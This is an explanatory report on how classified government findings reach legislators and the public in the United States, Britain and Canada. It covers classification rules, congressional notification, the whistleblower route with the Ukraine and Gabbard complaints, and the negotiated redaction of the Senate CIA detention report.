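# How Classified Government Findings Reach Legislators and the Public

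## What classification is and who can lift it

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its release could harm national security. It includes details such as troop movements and the names of informants. It also includes findings, which are the conclusions a government reaches, as distinct from the evidence and methods behind them. A finding might be that a foreign state has a certain weapon, that an agency broke the law, or that a new technology is dangerous. Legislators may need a finding to write a law or vote on a budget, and citizens may need it to judge their government, but the officials who hold it usually have legal reasons to keep it secret, and sometimes private ones. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have each developed ways to share findings with legislators and the public. Since June 2026, Americans have been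 arguing about how those ways apply to findings on dangerous AI capabilities.

### The American rules

Most American classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and any later president can rewrite it, though none has replaced this one. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from the National Archives, took part in a White House effort to reform the rules. That effort ran through 2024 and produced no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the office's director still treated the 2009 order as the governing text.

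Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must reasonably expect damage to national security if the information gets out, and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

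The expected damage from disclosure determines the classification level. The last column shows how many officials had authority to classify at each level in fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO.

| Level | Expected harm from disclosure | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | damage to national security | 4 |
| Secret | serious damage | 963 |
| Top Secret | exceptionally grave damage | 694 |

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, or choose the lower level if the doubt is about which level to use.

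Those 1,661 people, spread over 19 agencies, are the original classifiers: the president, the vice president, agency heads and others who hold the power by written delegation. They make very few of the decisions. Anyone with a clearance can generally classify "derivatively", by copying or summarising secret material and carrying over its marking, or by applying a marking from an agency's written guide. In the last government-wide count, from 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. So the person who writes a secret report has often not judged whether releasing it would cause harm, and the person who did may work in another agency.

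The agency that writes a classified document must mark the classification of each portion, down to the paragraph, usually with an abbreviation such as (S) for Secret or (U) for Unclassified at the start. A report marked Top Secret on its cover may therefore contain whole pages that no rule keeps from the public. If only a small part is classified, the author should put it in a classified addendum whenever feasible and leave the rest unclassified. A finding can often appear in an unclassified paragraph while the evidence for it, such as an intercepted call, stays in a classified one. But officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

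The classifier also sets a date or event for declassification, the formal decision that information no longer needs to be secret. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, with exceptions for human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction, among other things. Declassification on this schedule helps historians but is of little use to a legislator with a vote next month.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

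The Obama administration's order forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection.

The ban is difficult to apply because the words "in order to" make it depend on motive. A report on a botched operation will embarrass the agency and may also reveal how the agency works, and an official who cites the second reason has formally complied. The official has to record a reason, but citing one of the eight categories is enough. The test of harm does not help much because, as Harper fairly argues, "damage to the national security" is vague. She describes the State Department approving documents for release and the CIA overruling it.

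Only someone with authorised access to classified information can formally challenge its classification. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group that long followed government secrecy, reported ISOO figures showing that government employees brought hundreds of challenges in one year and that 8% succeeded. Most of the challenges came from a few agencies. The low success rate could mean that most markings are sound or that reviewers side with their colleagues. Either way, it covers only secrets that an insider chose to contest. Outsiders can ask for a review, but they have to describe the document without having seen it.

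Wrongful classification officially carries the same penalties as leaking, from a reprimand to dismissal, but the agency whose secret it is usually has to impose them. ISOO's director can order an agency to declassify something, though the agency can appeal to the president. The order creates no rights that a court would enforce. ISOO's inspections are also limited. In fiscal year 2024, its staff visited five agencies and read 161 classified documents. They found errors in 34% of them, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which is evidence of carelessness but little evidence either way about concealment.

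### Who can declassify

The power to declassify information belongs mainly to the agency that produced or first classified it, and no member of Congress has that power. The official who classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor and anyone the agency has authorized in writing. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can declassify material on intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the head of the agency it came from.

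Information that still meets the test for secrecy normally stays secret. Under the order's most important exception for findings, an agency head may decide in exceptional cases that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The decision is entirely discretionary, and no court can review it.

The president has authority over all these officials. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* that in July 2026 President Trump said his acting intelligence director could declassify whatever he liked. One former official warned that careless use of that power could expose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships or get people killed. The written rule is narrower, as it covers only intelligence matters and requires consultation. But the order is a presidential one, and a president can grant wider powers than it contains.

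### Clearance, need to know and members of Congress

To see classified information, an official needs a favourable decision on eligibility (the security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance makes its holder eligible for access but does not entitle them to see everything at its level. Executive branch officials decide separately, case by case, whether a person needs particular information for an authorised government task. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without a clearance to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information remains classified.

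Members of Congress do not need a security clearance. The Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, and only a constitutional amendment could add a security check to them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes this argument from the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress. The same reasoning applies to the president and Supreme Court justices.

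Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, so they don't need a background check, but they still face other restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the House intelligence committee can show a representative from outside the committee all, some or none of the classified material it holds, or offer a briefing instead of the documents. The executive branch can ask the committee to limit access. Representatives, unlike senators, must swear an oath of secrecy before they see anything classified. Staff generally need clearances, and a member's personal office may ordinarily have only two cleared people, so a legislator who reads a technical finding may have almost nobody to discuss it with.

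### Secrecy by order, by statute and by silence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear weapons data under the label "Restricted Data", and the Obama administration's order leaves their classification and declassification to that Act. Harper calls this the most notable exception in a system that otherwise runs almost entirely on executive orders. A president can rewrite an order alone, but amending the Act takes a vote of Congress.

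Congress could also legislate for other secrets, but mostly has not. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* suggested that legislators might want to examine the practice of leaving much of the policy to the executive. In 2000, Congress did create the Public Interest Declassification Board, which reviews records at legislators' request. According to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it can only make recommendations to the president.

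Much of what governments withhold is not classified. Some of it is "controlled unclassified information", which a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects for other reasons, such as privacy, business confidentiality or a police investigation. Agencies used to invent their own labels for this material, and the common system meant to replace them is late. ISOO found that only half of agencies had finished their policies by the end of fiscal year 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the end of 2029 as its target. The rest is ordinary unclassified material that nobody has published. No secrecy rule prevents its release, so there is nothing to declassify, but someone has to decide to release it or make the agency do so. Who can release a withheld finding therefore depends on whether it is classified, controlled or just unpublished.

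### The constitutional dispute

Presidents claim control over secrets as commander in chief, and they rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine refit facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing past drinking problems and criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. He lost his job because it required a clearance, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Court interpreted a statute and held that it did not allow the board to second-guess the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

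In passing, Justice Blackmun made the much broader claim that the president's authority to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Defenders of executive power have quoted the passage ever since. They less often quote a later line in the opinion, that courts are reluctant to intrude on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

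The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress traced the case through more than 180 later decisions and concluded that it has often been misread. He seems right on the facts. The case concerned one employee's dismissal. No committee had asked the Navy for anything, and the Court did not decide what happens when one does. Still, the broad passage does locate the power in the Constitution, so a statute that tried to take all control of secrets away from the president would meet a serious objection. How far Congress could go short of that remains open.

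Congress claims its own right to classified information because it cannot oversee agencies, fund them or legislate on national security without knowing what they know. The Atomic Energy Act is decent evidence that Congress can also write secrecy rules, since presidents have operated under that statute for more than seventy years. The two branches seldom litigate their claims. They usually bargain, and informal agreements between legislators and officials settle much of who sees what.

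### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers nearly all routine government work. Canada uses the same three names as the United States and has a separate "Protected" series for sensitive material, such as personal data, whose release would harm interests other than the national interest. The more relevant difference from the United States is that ordinary members of either parliament do not get access to secrets by virtue of their seats. Each country has instead set up a small committee by statute, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament in Britain and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in Canada. The prime minister has a large say in who sits on each committee, and the Canadian members must obtain security clearances.

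### Three audiences

"Telling Congress" can mean telling eight people or 535, and neither is the same as telling the public.

The smallest audience is a handful of legislators with authorised access. In the United States, the executive normally reports intelligence activities to the two intelligence committees. It may report some covert operations only to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees. Legislators with access receive this information through notifications, closed briefings and classified reports.

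A finding can reach legislators beyond the committees if a committee opens its files to other members, or if the executive briefs an entire chamber behind closed doors or sends a report with a classified annex, a secret attachment to a public text. Committees differ in how willing they are to share. The House Armed Services Committee's rules are meant to ensure access for any representative who asks and has a need to know, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the intelligence committee decides request by request. The finding stays classified, so members who have read it may vote on it but may not cite it in open debate to explain their vote.

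To reach the public, a finding must appear in a text that anyone can read. The executive can declassify the finding or write a sanitised version, with the secret parts removed or reworded, either by choice or because a statute requires one. A committee can negotiate the release of its own report. A citizen can file a request and, if the agency refuses, turn to a court or to an appeals panel that had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. Someone can also publish the finding without permission. This informs the public, but under the order a leak does not automatically declassify anything, and officials must keep treating the published information as secret.

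## How classified findings reach legislators

In the United States, sections 501 to 503 of the National Security Act of 1947, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, govern what the executive branch must tell the House and Senate intelligence committees and when.

### The duty to inform the committees

Under section 501, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and must report any illegal activity promptly. The committees have no veto, so an agency that has told them about a plan can carry it out over their objections.

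Section 502 of the Act places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every department or agency involved in intelligence. They must report significant failures and significant planned activities without being asked, in a written report that gives the relevant facts and explains why the failure or activity matters. They must also provide any other information about intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an agency's activities.

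The duty to inform the committees has an exception whose scope is unclear. Officials must inform them only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". But under section 501, nothing in the Act authorises anyone to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. The most natural way to reconcile the two provisions is that an agency may be careful about how it informs the committees, for instance by limiting who is in the room, but can't refuse merely because the information is secret. The three sections don't specify who would settle a disagreement about this.

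The Act also covers operations more clearly than conclusions, because its duty applies to "intelligence activities". A wiretap is plainly one, but a government laboratory's conclusion that a new technology is dangerous may not be, especially if the laboratory belongs to a department that does no intelligence work. The committees might then hear of the conclusion only if they knew to ask or if another statute required a report.

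Congress has closed a few gaps with narrower requirements. *Submission of covered documents and classified annexes*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the president to send the committees every executive order, memorandum and policy directive within seven days. An intelligence agency may not create a "controlled access program", a compartment with extra limits on who may know about it, until it has notified the committees and the leaders of both chambers. The director must then brief them on each program at least twice a year.

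If the executive ignores these duties, Congress's main leverage is its control over funding, since agencies can generally spend only on intelligence activities that Congress has specifically authorised. The committees can also issue subpoenas, hold up nominations or write a stricter deadline into the next bill. All of these measures take time, and most require a majority, which the president's own party may hold.

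### Reading rooms, staff and colleagues

Members read the most sensitive documents in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room built to prevent eavesdropping. They leave their phones outside and do not take the documents with them. Sometimes an official brings a document to the room, waits while the member reads it, and then takes it away, an arrangement called "read and return".

Committee staff with clearances do much of the reading and are often the only people on the legislators' side who know enough to question an agency's account. The Senate committee employs one designated aide for each of its members. However, the executive can ask to brief members without staff, and tends to do so when the subject is most sensitive.

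Members can pass some of this on. Section 501 requires each chamber, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to make rules that protect the information. It also requires the committees to promptly alert their chamber, or another committee, to any intelligence matter that needs its attention. The committee as a body controls this sharing, so a single member can't brief a colleague from another committee on their own. Under the Senate resolution that created its intelligence committee, a senator who discloses secrets without authority faces an ethics investigation and possibly censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for speeches in the chamber, but the chamber can still punish them.

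### Notice to eight leaders

Section 503 covers covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in writing. The statute calls this approval a "finding", which is different from an agency's conclusion. The president normally reports the approval to both committees before the operation begins.

Since 1980, Congress has allowed the president to notify only the Gang of Eight of a covert action when the president decides that limiting notice is essential to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Observers described some earlier notices to Congress as oral, often cursory and limited to the committees' leaders and one or two senior aides, the Congressional Research Service (2019) reported.

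Congress tightened the rules in 2010, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show. The president must now give the eight leaders written reasons for limiting the notice. The president must also tell the other committee members that a limited notice exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, the president must either give every committee member access to the document or give the eight leaders a new statement of reasons. A president can keep renewing those reasons, so the restriction can last indefinitely. A president can also give no advance notice, provided he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay, although the statute does not define "timely".

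The option to notify eight members of Congress instead of the two intelligence committees applies only to covert action, and the definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Those activities fall under section 502, which has no such option.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. Officials told only a few legislators about the program, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, who attended a briefing on July 17, 2003.

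Rockefeller handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices and published it in December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed the program.

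Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that a senator has plenty of ways to pressure the executive and that Rockefeller had not used them. That is partly fair, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the full committee or tried to restrict the agency's budget. But he would have needed other senators' votes, and he was not free to tell them what they would be voting on.

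When the story broke, President Bush defended the program partly by pointing out that leaders in Congress had been briefed on it more than a dozen times. Rockefeller's attendance became evidence that Congress had known, even though he had objected privately, without effect. In January 2006 Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service concluded that the limited notice appeared inconsistent with the law if the program was intelligence collection rather than covert action. In that case, the full committees and their staff should have been told years earlier.

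### The British and Canadian committees

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates candidates after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house appoints its members from those nominees. Serving ministers cannot be members. The members elect their own chair, which limits the prime minister's control. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, whom the government had favoured, and the Conservative Party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day.

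When the committee asks MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for information, the head of the agency must provide it unless a secretary of state decides otherwise. The minister can withhold sensitive information, such as the identity of a source or material from a foreign government that objects to its disclosure, if national security requires it. The minister can also withhold anything they would think it proper to refuse an ordinary select committee, for reasons that need not involve national security. The Act provides no appeal against either kind of refusal. It also bars the committee from examining most continuing operations unless the government agrees.

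Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians is technically not a committee of Parliament. The cabinet appoints its members, up to eleven of them, on the prime minister's recommendation and can remove them. The 2017 Act that created the committee entitles members to any department's information that bears on their work, with some fixed exceptions, including cabinet confidences, the identities of confidential sources and police investigations that may lead to a prosecution. A minister may also refuse to provide "special operational information", roughly the details of secret operations and methods, if providing it would injure national security. The minister has to give reasons, but the decision is final.

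Canadian members give up more for their access than British or American ones. They cannot claim parliamentary privilege for unauthorised disclosures, so a prosecutor can use even a speech in the House of Commons against them. Ryan Alford, a law professor, challenged this rule in court. An Ontario judge agreed with him in 2022, but the province's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2024, and Alford took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

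American presidents, unlike the British and Canadian prime ministers, have no formal say in who sits on the intelligence committees. However, the British and Canadian Acts specify who may refuse to give the committees information and on what grounds, while the American "due regard" clause does not.

None of these rules helps a committee that does not know there is something to ask about. In February 2022 a British defence official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. The government discovered the breach in August 2023 and obtained a court order that banned reporting of the leak and of the order itself. The order lasted until July 15, 2025, and ministers did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about the leak before then. The government may have had good reason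 to keep the leak from the Taliban, but that hardly explains keeping it from the committee's nine members, who routinely handle secrets and were already bound to secrecy. The committee found out when the public did and then demanded the intelligence assessments behind the order.

### The whistleblower route

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act lets employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies send Congress a complaint of "urgent concern". The term covers a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting an urgent concern, but not differences of opinion about policy.

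The complaint goes first to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. According to the U.S. Code, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to forward the inspector general's submission, with any comments, to the intelligence committees. The inspector general must notify the employee within three days of each step.

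If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first get instructions from the director on how to do so securely. This gives the director some control over complaints that may be about the director. The statute sets no deadline for the instructions, and it bars courts from reviewing anything the director or the inspector general does under the procedure.

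#### Ukraine, 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to help his re-election campaign. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26, the day of the deadline. Maguire had seven days to forward it to Congress, but his office instead asked the Justice Department whether he had to.

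The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), first issued in classified form on September 3, concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern. It held that the statute covered only misconduct in intelligence activities under the director's authority. The complaint was about a president's phone call with a foreign leader, which the opinion treated as diplomacy, and the president is not a member of the intelligence community. None of the statute's deadlines therefore applied, and the lawyers sent the complaint to the Justice Department's Criminal Division instead.

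The opinion is a respectable reading of the law in force at the time. But it let the executive branch overrule the inspector general on whether Congress should hear an allegation against the president. The complaint still reached Congress because Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that it existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, the press reported the story, and Maguire handed over the complaint on September 25, a month after he had received it.

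Congress changed the statute twice in 2022. Inspectors general now have sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so the Justice Department could not repeat its intervention. The definition no longer requires that the activity fall under the director's authority or involve classified information. But it must still be an intelligence activity, so an inspector general who shared the department's view of the phone call could reject the same complaint today.

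Atkinson's handling of the case remains in dispute. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accused him of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. The complaint was second-hand, as the Justice Department noted in 2019. But the White House record of the call, published that September, showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Joe Biden, which was the central allegation.

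#### The complaint about Director Gabbard

The next major case stalled at the security instructions. On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee completed a complaint alleging that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes. The Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) identified the target as Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, who denied any wrongdoing.

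The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, ruled on June 4 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee asked to go to the committees directly, and Johnson's office requested instructions from Gabbard's office the same day. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. That decision did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress. The employee's lawyers learned of it only in February 2026, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), although the rule required notice within three days.

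The inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least monthly. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, later gave several reasons for the delay, including the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). Gabbard's general counsel did not have access to the complaint until December 1. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard on December 4, and White House lawyers then considered whether to claim executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep some information from Congress. Gabbard gave her approval on January 30, 2026, 238 days after the first request.

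Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2. Members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff began reading it on a read-and-return basis. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the eight had negotiated for six months to get it, according to the Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). After reading it, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, agreed that it was not credible and called the affair a smear.

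Democrats argued that Gabbard had broken a 21-day limit (14 days for the inspector general and seven for the director). Gabbard replied that the limit applies only to complaints that are both urgent and apparently credible, as Martina reported in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*. The statute is less clear than either side suggested, but Gabbard was probably right. It requires the inspector general to decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and, on making "such a determination", to send it to the director. Read literally, this could include a complaint that the inspector general has found not credible. But the statute gives employees a separate path for such complaints, which they would hardly need if every complaint went forward anyway. The government's standing guidance, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures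 for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, also has the inspector general forward only credible complaints.

Gabbard had a weaker case on the instructions. She said that nobody had told her they were needed until December 4 and that she then took "immediate action", but she did not approve the delivery for another eight weeks. Whistleblower Aid, which represents the complainant, conceded that her office might be technically correct that the law sets no deadline, but argued that no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an unlimited wait.

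The eight leaders' access also fell short of the in-person meeting with the committees that the complainant had requested. Gabbard's general counsel warned the complainant's lawyer that such a meeting could lead to criminal charges if either the lawyer or the complainant mishandled secrets. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that the complainant still had no instructions in late February. The eight had read a heavily redacted version of the complaint. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called that unprecedented and asked whether the president had made the claim himself.

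In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill whose Section 306 would require security guidance within seven calendar days of a whistleblower's notice, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A deadline would have helped in this case, but it would not address a claim of executive privilege.

#### How often the route works

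The most important step is the inspector general's first decision, whether a complaint is an urgent concern. If he rules that it is not, the process ends, and the employee may tell the committees only that the complaint exists and when it was filed. Fox has said he would probably have ruled that way on the Gabbard complaint.

Fox's office received seven urgent concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none had reached the committees by the end of that period, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Fox rejected three as not urgent. Two came from people who did not qualify to use the procedure, one employee withdrew, and one case was still open. One of the two ineligible complainants alleged that a defence contractor had passed off products based on top-secret information as open-source research. That complainant's employer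 was outside the intelligence community, so the inspector general sent the allegation to other investigators. Some rejections look straightforward, such as that of a grievance about an individual employment matter, so the count alone doesn't show that the screening is too strict.

Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House committee that his office had received 52 such complaints in five fiscal years and that a review had found "systemic delays" in how the office handled them. In one case from January 2026, he asked another agency's inspector general for records. That office said it knew of none, although it had been reviewing the same matter for eight days. On the 14th day, Fox had to rule without being confident that he had the evidence he needed. He was asking Congress for more power at the time, which gave him a reason to stress obstruction. But the statute does forbid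 him to subpoena government agencies, so he depends on the cooperation of the people he is investigating.

### The case for confidential access, and the objection

The argument for briefing a few legislators in secret is that otherwise officials would often tell nobody. Officials can describe a failure or a doubtful source more candidly when they don't expect their words to be published. A closed briefing can also happen within hours, because nothing has to be declassified first. And a small group is less likely to leak than a large one, if only because investigators would have fewer suspects.

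Fear of leaks affects what Congress receives. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump declared them obliterated. News outlets then published a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only months. White House officials told reporters that they would put less classified material on CAPNET, a network through which agencies share documents with Congress. They did not publicly show that the leak had come from a legislator. Legislators still received closed briefings that week, but the episode showed that the executive can easily restrict a channel serving hundreds of people because it suspects one of them.

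The objection to confidential access is that a legislator who learns a secret finding in a briefing may not repeat it to voters, and often not to colleagues, while one who guesses the same thing from press reports can talk about it freely. Officials can then answer critics by saying that Congress knew. This matters a great deal when one senator hears a technical briefing alone, but less when a whole committee with expert staff has the finding, because its members can compare notes, question the agency and write a law or a budget based on what they know. The 2010 reforms gave the other committee members a general description of what the eight leaders had heard about covert action, but they did not give a leader in Rockefeller's position the right to bring a lawyer or an engineer.

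## How a committee negotiates a sanitised report with the agencies

An oversight committee can take a finding beyond closed briefings by writing its own report and negotiating with the agencies over a sanitised version for the public. The committee decides what the report concludes. The agencies are supposed to argue only about which passages would reveal secrets, though they have sometimes gone further.

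### How the bargaining works

The committee adopts a secret report, usually by a vote, and sends it to the agencies so they can correct errors. The agencies then mark the passages whose release they believe would harm national security. Committee staff, who have read the same documents, contest the markings, for example by showing that a fact is already public or that an agency has not explained the harm.

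Some disputes end when the agency drops its objection or the committee deletes the passage. In others, the two sides agree on different wording. A code name can replace the location of a secret prison, a pseudonym can replace an officer's name, and a general sentence can summarise a missing paragraph. A good substitute lets readers follow who did what without revealing the secret. When staff can't agree, the dispute goes to the committee's chair and the head of the agency, and then to the president's or prime minister's office. The executive normally makes the final decision, although the Senate's rules let its intelligence committee seek a vote on publishing over the president's objection.

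Delay usually favours the agencies. An election can remove the committee's chair or its majority, and a finding is much less useful once the decision it bears on has been made. The agencies also know more than the committee about the harm publication could do. If an agency warns that a foreign intelligence service could identify an officer from a few scattered details, the committee has few independent experts to ask.

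The committee's best threat is to reject a heavily redacted version and tell the press why, which is awkward for a government that has promised openness. The committee also has its usual leverage over nominations and budgets. Delay hurts the executive too, because people speculate about what it is hiding.

### The Senate report on CIA detention

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons overseas and interrogated some of them using methods such as waterboarding, a form of mock drowning. The Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate. Republican staff withdrew that year, after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation into the same events. Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, told the Senate in *CIA Oversight Report* (2014) that the remaining staff worked through more than six million pages of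 documents.

The committee adopted the report on December 13, 2012, by nine votes to six. It was more than 6,700 pages long and had 38,000 footnotes. The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh methods were ineffective and far more brutal than the agency had admitted, and that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about them. The staff had examined 20 cases that the CIA presented as successes of the program and found that the evidence did not support that claim in any of them.

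#### From adoption to the vote on release

The committee asked the executive branch for comments by February 15, 2013, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA replied more than four months late, in June, and disputed many of the conclusions. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, later said the reply led the staff to correct one bullet point. Where the CIA reached a different conclusion, the staff noted this in the report.

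Relations got much worse in January 2014, when CIA officers searched the computers that the committee's staff were using in a building leased by the CIA. The officers had no permission, and the agency had agreed not to search the computers. The staff had found drafts of an internal CIA review in the files that supported many of their findings. After the search, the agency asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Udall, 2014) reports that the CIA's own inspector general later found the search improper and the accusation baseless. Mark Udall was a Democratic member of the committee and a fierce critic of the CIA's leadership, but here he was reporting the inspector general's findings.

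On April 3, 2014, the committee voted to seek the release of the executive summary and the findings. Feinstein later gave the vote as 12 to 3, although news reports at the time gave it as 11 to 3. The summary ran to 499 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations*. Feinstein decided not to submit the full report for review because that would have delayed the summary. Her decision was probably wise, since the agencies and the committee needed 250 days to agree on the summary, and at the same pace a text more than 13 times as long would have taken about nine years.

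#### The first redactions

Feinstein and Udall had asked the White House to lead the review itself. According to Udall, it gave the job to the CIA, the subject of the report. In *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*, James Clapper (2014), then Director of National Intelligence, described an interagency process led by his office. The two accounts are compatible if Clapper's office coordinated the work while CIA officers marked most of the text.

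The redacted summary reached the committee on August 1. Clapper said that more than 85% of the text was declassified and that half of the redactions were in footnotes. The footnote redactions mattered because the footnotes cited the CIA records on which the committee had based its conclusions. Feinstein announced that evening that she would hold the report "until further notice", according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Reviewing Redactions in Senate Torture Report* (2014). Four days later, in a statement reproduced in Bennett's *Senator Feinstein* (2014), she said that the redactions removed or obscured key facts supporting the findings.

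The Intercept (2014) reported that reviewers had blacked out evidence that information the CIA credited to torture had come from other sources. Without that evidence, a reader would have had only the committee's word against the CIA's on whether the methods worked. Udall said that the CIA had also tried to black out material from declassified government reports, news articles, and agency-cleared books by former officers.

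Senator Rockefeller, who had objected privately to the wiretapping program in 2003, was still on the committee. In the debate that Reid opened, he complained that the White House had sometimes asked the committee to hide the redactions themselves, so that readers could not tell that anything was missing. He also argued that some of the redactions broke the president's own ban on using secrecy to conceal lawbreaking or embarrassment. Unlike most critics who make that accusation, he had read the redacted text, but he could not disclose it to support his claim.

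#### The fight over pseudonyms

In 2009 the committee and the CIA agreed to refer to CIA officers by pseudonyms that the agency supplied, but in 2014 the CIA insisted on removing the pseudonyms too. An official working on the release argued that a pseudonym offers little protection from exposure, according to Ballotpedia's *CIA interrogation tactics investigation*. This argument has some force, because a pseudonym connects everything one officer did across hundreds of pages, and a foreign intelligence service could compare that record with what it already knows.

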